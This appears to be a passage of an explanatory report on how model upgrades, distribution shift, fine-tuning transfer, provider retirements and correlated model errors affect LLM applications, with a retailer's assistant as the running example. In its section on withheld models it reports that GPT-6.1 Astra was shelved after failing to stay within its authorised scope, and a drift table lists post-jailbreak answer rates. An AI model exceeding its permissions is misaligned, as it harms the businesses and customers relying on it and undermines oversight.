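2. MAUVE sorts similar prompts into clusters and calculates each cluster's share of the old prompts, P, and of the new ones, Q.
3. It forms mixtures of the two, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1.
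4. It measures how far P and Q each are from every mixture, using KL divergence, and plots the results as a curve. The score is based on the area under that curve.

A score near 1 means the two sets of prompts are very similar, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average. The scores were 0.61 for different user groups, 0.54 for different periods and 0.05 for different places.

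Judging from the examples, later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, and heavy users often reused a template. The differences between places are harder to interpret. The examples from Pennsylvania include two requests for scripts about college sports teams, so a few people with unusual interests may have written many of the prompts from one place.

The retailer could calculate MAUVE between last year's messages and the app's. It should first calculate the score between two random halves of last year's messages, to see what score to expect when nothing has changed.

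### What a 73% loss rate means

Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 datasets, producing 81 models. Each dataset contained prompts and the answers that OpenAI's models had given. They compared each fine-tuned model with a matched model, trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. For a test on prompts from California, for example, one model might have trained on prompts from Tokyo and the matched model on other prompts from California. GPT-4o judged which model answered each test prompt better.

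The mismatched model lost 73% of comparisons on average, which doesn't mean its accuracy fell by 73%. If GPT-4o had scored every answer from the matched model 9 out of 10 and every answer from the mismatched model 8, the loss rate would be 100% even though both models answered well. A builder therefore can't tell from the loss rate how many customers would get a wrong answer.

| Shift | Settings | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
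|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The results for shifts over time are much less alarming than the average. Leaving out ties, the mismatched model won about 46% of those comparisons. This may be partly because the two models had similar training data, since the matched model trained on the same earlier months as the mismatched one, plus more recent months.

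MAUVE also predicted the size of the loss poorly across different kinds of shift. Prompts differed less between user groups than over time, but the loss rate between user groups was twice as high. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a score of 0.54, the same as the average over time, yet the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's. A builder can use MAUVE to detect that prompts have changed, but needs graded answers to tell whether the change affects performance.

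The results for groups and places are surprisingly one-sided, given that all the prompts were supposed to be in English. Generally better training data for one group can't explain them, because Seegmiller and Preum tested each pair in both directions and the matched model usually won both ways. The judge may have favoured a familiar style of answer over a more useful one, since its criteria included creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, and it had no reference answers. Its prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the two answers, which is weaker protection against position bias than running each comparison in both orders. But position bias would probably have affected the time comparisons too, and those were fairly even.

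These results are weak evidence about frontier models. Seegmiller and Preum started from models that had only been pretrained, so fine-tuning on one narrow set of prompts had to teach them how to answer users. Commercial models learn this from far more varied data before a builder receives them. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones, but that doesn't show how a much larger model with extensive post-training would behave. The study is more relevant to a retailer that fine-tunes a small open model on its own customers' conversations.

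### Moving fine-tuning to a new base model

Suppose the retailer fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. Fine-tuning produced a separate set of weights based on that model, and these weights don't change when a better model is released. If the retailer switches to the new model, it gets that model's gains but loses the fine-tuning. To have both, it must fine-tune the new model.

OpenAI is ending fine-tuning on its own platform. According to OpenAI, new customers lost access in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models also stop working when the provider retires their base model, and the retirement date for GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027. Microsoft has set later dates for fine-tuning OpenAI models on its own service, but it offers only some older ones, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

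OpenAI told developers that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, according to an email quoted by Tessl. The builder may therefore not need fine-tuning to get a particular output format, but would still have to put the retailer's own rules in the prompt, such as how to tell a late parcel from a lost one.

With an open model, the builder may be able to move its fine-tuning without repeating it. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtract the old base model's weights from the old fine-tuned model's and add the difference to the new base:

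new tuned model ≈ new base + (old tuned model − old base).

If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and the same weight in the new base model is 0.48, the method adds the 0.03 difference to get 0.51. It requires the weights of the old base model, the fine-tuned model and the new base model, and the two base models must have the same structure.

The test used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Meta had released each as a base model and as an "Instruct" model, which was trained further to follow instructions. The third row of this table shows the Llama 3.1 base model with Llama 3.0's instruction training added.

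| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6% | 19.3% | 66.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 base + old training | 79.8% | 29.9% | 65.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5% | 50.3% | 72.9% | 80.5% |

The transferred model followed instructions well, but it scored close to the old Instruct model and well below the new one in maths and knowledge. The two base models differed by at most 2 points on these tests, so most of the improvement between versions must have come from the new instruction training. When the researchers added that training to the old base, its score on competition maths rose from 17.3% to 44.7%. A builder who moves fine-tuning from an old base model to a new one may therefore miss the part of the upgrade that helps most.

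It may be better to fine-tune the Instruct model and transfer only that extra training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried this with three languages, using a test of general knowledge:

| Language | Old model, fine-tuned | New model, untuned | New model + old fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 30.8% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
| Turkish | 43.2% | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Sinhala | 29.0% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

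The transfer kept the benefit of fine-tuning in Malagasy and Turkish. In Sinhala, the new model already scored higher than the old fine-tuned one, and transferring the old fine-tuning slightly lowered its score. Most of these scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

The two models also need to be similar. In an experiment with five checkpoints of OLMo 2, moving maths training from the fourth checkpoint to the fifth gave 77.1% on GSM8K, compared with 75.5% for training the fifth directly. Moving the training from the first checkpoint instead gave 19.6%, below the 65.5% that the fifth scored without fine-tuning. Further training raised the 19.6% to 78.6%. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents another way to move fine-tuning between versions without retraining, and likewise warns that builders should validate the updated model.

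### Whether retuning keeps the new model's gains

A better model seems to keep part of its advantage when both models are fine-tuned on the same data. On Stacey and colleagues' harder OOD sets, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o mini by 12.1 points before fine-tuning and by 6.3 points afterwards, although the two then had nearly the same ID accuracy. Both also scored far higher on these sets than DeBERTa-large, an older model that scored only 48.4% on them despite reaching 93.1% on SNLI after training on the full dataset.

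This evidence is indirect because the models come from different developers and had different training settings. A direct test would be to fine-tune two successive versions of one commercial model on the same data and compare them on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Neither Stacey and colleagues nor Seegmiller and Preum did this. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared successive versions, but mostly on whether the fine-tuned skill survived. When they tested retuned models on three other tasks, models that had the old fine-tuning transferred first scored within about 2 points of those that were only retuned.

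The OLMo experiments also show that narrow fine-tuning can help on other datasets. Training the last checkpoint on maths raised its score on ASDiv, a different set of school problems, from 28.1% to 81.8%. That checkpoint had no instruction training, so it had much more to gain than a commercial model would.

The retailer should therefore compare three candidates on both last year's messages and the app's: its current fine-tuned model, the new model with the category rules in its prompt, and the new model after fine-tuning. If the prompted model does nearly as well as the new fine-tuned one on last year's messages and better on the app's, the retailer can stop fine-tuning. Future upgrades would then need at most a new prompt.

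## Provider control over upgrades and the failures applications share

Builders can test models, rewrite prompts and fine-tune, but they don't fully control when their applications move to a different model. The provider decides when a model alias switches to a new model, how its service handles each request and when an old model stops working. Thousands of applications use the same few models, so one decision or mistake by a provider can affect all of them at once.

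### How upgrades arrive

| Route | Who sets the date | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The builder selects a new snapshot | Builder | Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| An alias moves to a newer version | Provider | OpenAI moved "chat-latest" in June, August and October |
| The serving system changes | Provider | OpenAI repaired the way two models receive images |
| The old snapshot retires | Provider sets a deadline | GPT-5 stops working on 11 December |

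The alias "chat-latest" points to a model that OpenAI currently uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* says that this model will change regularly and recommends other models for live products. Some of the changes are stylistic. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Model release notes* announced an update that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone in both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI acknowledges in *What to expect when models change* that even subtle changes in how a model responds may affect people's workflows.

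The serving system is everything the provider runs around the model's weights, including the software that converts a photograph into a form the model can read. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed an image encoding bug that had degraded both models' image understanding, and advised builders whose products use images to rerun their tests. If the retailer's assistant assessed photographs of damaged boots, a builder who tested GPT-6 Sol on 24 September might have rejected it for a weakness that OpenAI fixed the next day.

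### Drift between two GPT-4 snapshots

In the spring of 2023, many users suspected that OpenAI's models were getting worse. Willison (2023) quotes OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick, who replied that in the API "the models are static there". *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences. Both claims can be true, since a snapshot can stay fixed while the next one behaves differently. An application that used an alias would have encountered these differences when the alias switched to the new snapshot.

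| GPT-4 test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passes its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passes after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Research questions answered through agent software | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Sensitive questions answered after a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |

The well-known fall in the code score from 52% to 10% came from a change in formatting. The June model had started to put Markdown symbols around its programs, and the test software submitted the symbols along with the code. With the symbols removed, the June model's programs were better than the March model's. But an unchanged product that ran the code as it arrived would still have got the 10% result. Formatting also helps to explain the jump from 1.2% to 37.8% on research questions, because the March model often had the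 answer but didn't write it in the format that the agent software expected.

The result on prime numbers has a similar weakness. The June model called nearly 99% of the 1,000 numbers composite, and half of them were prime, so it scored about 50%. It would have scored almost 100% on a test with only composite numbers and about 2% on one with only primes. It had also stopped working through the problem, writing about 4 characters per answer instead of 638. When the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so most of the decline came from the model ignoring the instruction to reason step by step.

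Chen and colleagues checked that the differences were larger than ordinary randomness. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between the two snapshots, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% when they ran the same snapshot twice. But they chose their tasks to show that drift exists, not to estimate how large it usually is. They report that *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month and some of them every day, mostly found shifts below 5%.

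### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants and image generators. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown date for its main Gemini models, according to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026).

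These promises have exceptions. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would stop working on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI lists no such reason for these models. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the notice was shorter than the required period.

Switching from a snapshot to its alias doesn't avoid a retirement. In a forum thread called *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after the dated snapshot behind it was retired. OpenAI now lists both names with the same shutdown date.

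Migrating early has a drawback too. In June 2026, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told users of its older image generators to move to gpt-image-2 by December. In November it announced that it would retire gpt-image-2 in February 2027. A builder who moved promptly would have to migrate twice in about eight months, while one who waited would have a newer successor to choose from but less time to test it.

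OpenAI is also withdrawing some of the tools that builders use to manage such changes. It plans to shut down its prompt storage service and its testing platform on 30 November 2026. Builders who keep their prompts and tests there will have to move them elsewhere while preparing for the model retirements that follow in December and January.

### What developers did when their models retired

Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, to measure how developers respond to model retirements. The search found 22,555 commits (recorded changes to a project), and Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

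In the raw data, 72% of those 3,933 commits came after the shutdown date. Two people checked a sample of 300 matched commits and judged that only 62% were real migrations. The rest mostly updated documentation or lists of models. False matches were more common before the shutdown date, so correcting for them raised the estimated share of migrations after shutdown to 82%, with a 95% range of 79% to 84%. The median migration came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

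Late migrations were less common when the provider gave a full year's notice, but the pattern at shorter periods is uneven:

| Retired model or service | Notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 days | 71% |
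| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. On that estimate, if 90% of migrations were late with 60 days' notice, 78% would be late with 120 days and 67% with 180.

The estimate is less certain than thousands of commits would suggest, because notice periods differ only between retirements and the comparison included just 13. The correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.06). The Assistants API also has a large influence on the result. It was a whole interface rather than a model, so its users had to rewrite code instead of changing a name, which may have made them plan earlier. Without it, an average of about 77% of migrations were late for OpenAI's retirements with 179 to 234 days' notice, compared with 89% for Anthropic's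 with 60 to 114 days. Longer notice probably helps, but six months has not been enough to get most developers to migrate in time.

A firm shutdown date may also affect when developers migrate. In the week after three of Anthropic's model retirements, migrations rose to 25 times their earlier level. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash by two months, and developers left it at a steady rate before and after the final date.

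Experience and preparation made little difference to how late projects migrated. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of first migrations were late, as were 73% of later ones. Projects that already used an abstraction layer (software that routes requests to different models) made small changes but were about as late as the others. Only 8% of migrations that named a new model moved to a different provider.

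### Renaming without testing

Most migrations were small, with a median of two changed files and 14 added lines. In 94% of migrations, the developer had to edit source code because the model's name was written there instead of in a settings file. Kim describes 93% of migrations as simple renaming, but that figure covers every migration that neither had nor added an abstraction layer, and some of those changed more than the name.

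Few developers seem to have compared the old and new models before switching, let alone on unfamiliar inputs. About 8% of the matched commits changed prompts, 4.5% mentioned a set of tests and 11% added a line of code that checks results, though some developers may have tested a new model without recording it on GitHub. Those who didn't compare the models would have learned about any loss of robustness from their users.

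Applications with fine-tuned models needed far larger changes, because retiring a base model also retires its fine-tuned versions. Their median migration touched 14 files and added 693 lines, compared with 2 files and 6 lines for applications that only used prompts. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 62 such migrations, and Kim identified them from the content of the changes, so a longer change was more likely to contain something that looked like fine-tuning. In the subset that people had checked, the median number of added lines ranged from 224 to 411 for applications with agents, retrieval or fine-tuning.

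### Why a late migration may not be a repair

A migration after the shutdown date doesn't always mean that an application had broken. Among the genuine late migrations in the checked sample, 40% repaired a live product, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% tidied up lists of models. If those shares hold beyond the sample, about a third of all genuine migrations were repairs made after shutdown.

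The others have several innocent explanations. Some applications were not in active use. Some developers may have switched models earlier, through a setting outside the published code, and removed the old name later. Models also sometimes keep working after their official shutdown dates. In replies to *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that one model still worked four days after its listed shutdown. But a developer who repairs a broken product may write only "update model" in the commit, so 40% could be too low.

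In 8% of genuine migrations, the application had hidden the error from its users. One application that identified dog breeds from pictures had answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The retailer's assistant could fail in the same way if its software filed a message under late parcels whenever an error occurred.

Public commits also give an incomplete picture of who migrates late, with errors in both directions:

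- Kim excluded commits made more than 30 days before an announcement. A team that had already moved to a better model by then doesn't count as an early migration.
- The search terms included "model_not_found", an error that developers see only when a model is unavailable. This favours late migrations.
- Abandoned applications never migrate, so the study misses products that broke and stayed broken.
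- Companies usually keep the code of commercial products private. Popular public projects were no earlier than obscure ones, but a business with paying customers may still behave differently.

The 82% is therefore an estimate for public projects that migrated around the time a model was retired and recorded the migration. It doesn't mean that 82% of applications stop working when a provider retires a model.

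### After 23 October 2026

OpenAI scheduled its largest set of model retirements up to that point for 23 October 2026, with 184 days' notice. The set included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, along with many fine-tuned versions. In replies to the announcement, some developers objected that they had spent a lot of time tuning these models to their needs.

OpenAI appears to have gone ahead with the shutdown, because it no longer lists these models among its upcoming retirements. This isn't direct confirmation, and OpenAI's changelog, which recorded the end of the Assistants API in August, had no similar entry for these models in the two weeks after 23 October. How many applications broke is also unknown, since Kim left this retirement out of the timing results while it was still pending. OpenAI's earlier retirements with about six months' notice suggest that many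 developers will have migrated late.

### Gains that a provider withholds or withdraws

An application can't benefit from a new model's robustness if the provider doesn't release the model. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI released two cheaper models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, but had not listed GPT-6.1 Astra for API customers by 5 November. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI later launched GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work, so the gap was probably temporary.

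Withholding that model may have benefited builders. An assistant that handles Portuguese complaints better but exceeds its permissions could cost the retailer more than it saves.

Providers can also restrict a model to particular customers or withdraw access from existing ones. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, only to organisations it has approved. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought the coding application Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. It is unclear whether access ended that day, but the announcement shows that an application can face losing all of a provider's models for reasons unrelated to the models' quality or age.

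### When many applications fail the same people

Suppose three retailers build their assistants on the same model. A customer whose dialect the model misreads may get a wrong answer from all three, whereas one of three unrelated models might have understood her. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this a systemic failure, meaning that every system a person deals with fails that person. For k systems with failure rates p₁ to p_k, they measure it with the ratio

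H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k).

The denominator is the rate expected if the failures were independent. If each of the three assistants fails 10% of customers, the expected share of customers failed by all three is 0.1%. If the actual share is 2%, H is 20.

An upgrade can reduce each retailer's failures while increasing systemic ones. Suppose the three retailers used different models with those figures, then all moved to a better one that fails 6% of customers. Because they now share a model, all three might fail the same 5% of customers, up from 2%. H rises much more, from 20 to about 231, partly because its highest possible value grows as failure rates fall. The plain rate of systemic failure is easier to interpret when the old and new models differ in accuracy.

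Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with shared components to have more systemic failures. Experiments with credit and census data mostly supported this for shared training data. Classifiers trained on exactly the same examples generally had a higher H than classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source, although the two groups had nearly identical error rates.

The results for shared models were mixed. On celebrity photographs, classifiers built on CLIP had a lower H than classifiers trained on the photographs alone. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's broad pretraining kept the classifiers from learning quirks of the small dataset. On text, training only the last layer of a shared model led to a higher H than fine-tuning all of it. Applications that send different prompts to one unmodified model share more than any of these classifiers did, but the study didn't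 test such applications.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using a second provider would be a good remedy if its models failed on different inputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested a closely related question, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer. For models A and B, they measured

agreement given that both err = P(A's answer = B's answer | A wrong and B wrong).

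Leaving out right answers is important, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

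Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, two good models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions were multiple-choice, so the figures may not apply to current models writing replies to customers.

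The finding still matters for a builder who uses a second model to check the first. If both models get a four-option question wrong, their answers would differ and reveal the problem 67% of the time if errors were random, but only 40% of the time at the first leaderboard's average rate of agreement. The measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong. The retailer could find out by running both on its own messages and counting the cases that neither handles correctly.

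### Shared repairs against shared failures

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, almost every applicant would get an interview somewhere. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, though some may have been a poor fit for the job.

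Sharing a model also had benefits. In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. When all firms used the same model, the successful applicants had more offers to choose from and ended up at firms they preferred. The firms hired the best-qualified people when they used the latest models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the harm from the models making more similar errors.

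That balance might change under distribution shift. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) describe a common worry that a shared, more accurate algorithm improves decisions in normal conditions but does much worse after an unexpected shock. They show that sharing can be harmful even without a shock. Neither Bommasani and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared shared failures on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so how much a shift increases them is unknown.

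One clear advantage of shared failures is that a provider can repair them all at once. OpenAI's correction to image encoding improved every application that sent images to GPT-6 Sol or Luna, including those whose builders had never noticed a problem. Suppose a fault like that degrades 1,000 applications for three days, for a total of 3,000 days of poor service. If each application had its own model, and 100 of them had a fault that took 30 days to find and fix, the total would be the same. Sharing a model is better if separate teams are slower or make more mistakes, and worse if the provider is slow to act. Equal totals can still affect customers differently, because during a shared fault they can't get better service by switching to a competitor.

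Retirements may make shared failures more common by reducing the number of models in use. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to replace six models due to retire by April 2027, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 nano. If most builders take that advice, applications that now have different weaknesses will have the same ones. Keeping a second provider ready would protect the retailer against a shutdown or a loss of access. Falling back to an old model works only until that model retires. Sending a message to a member of staff is safer when most models misread it in the same way.
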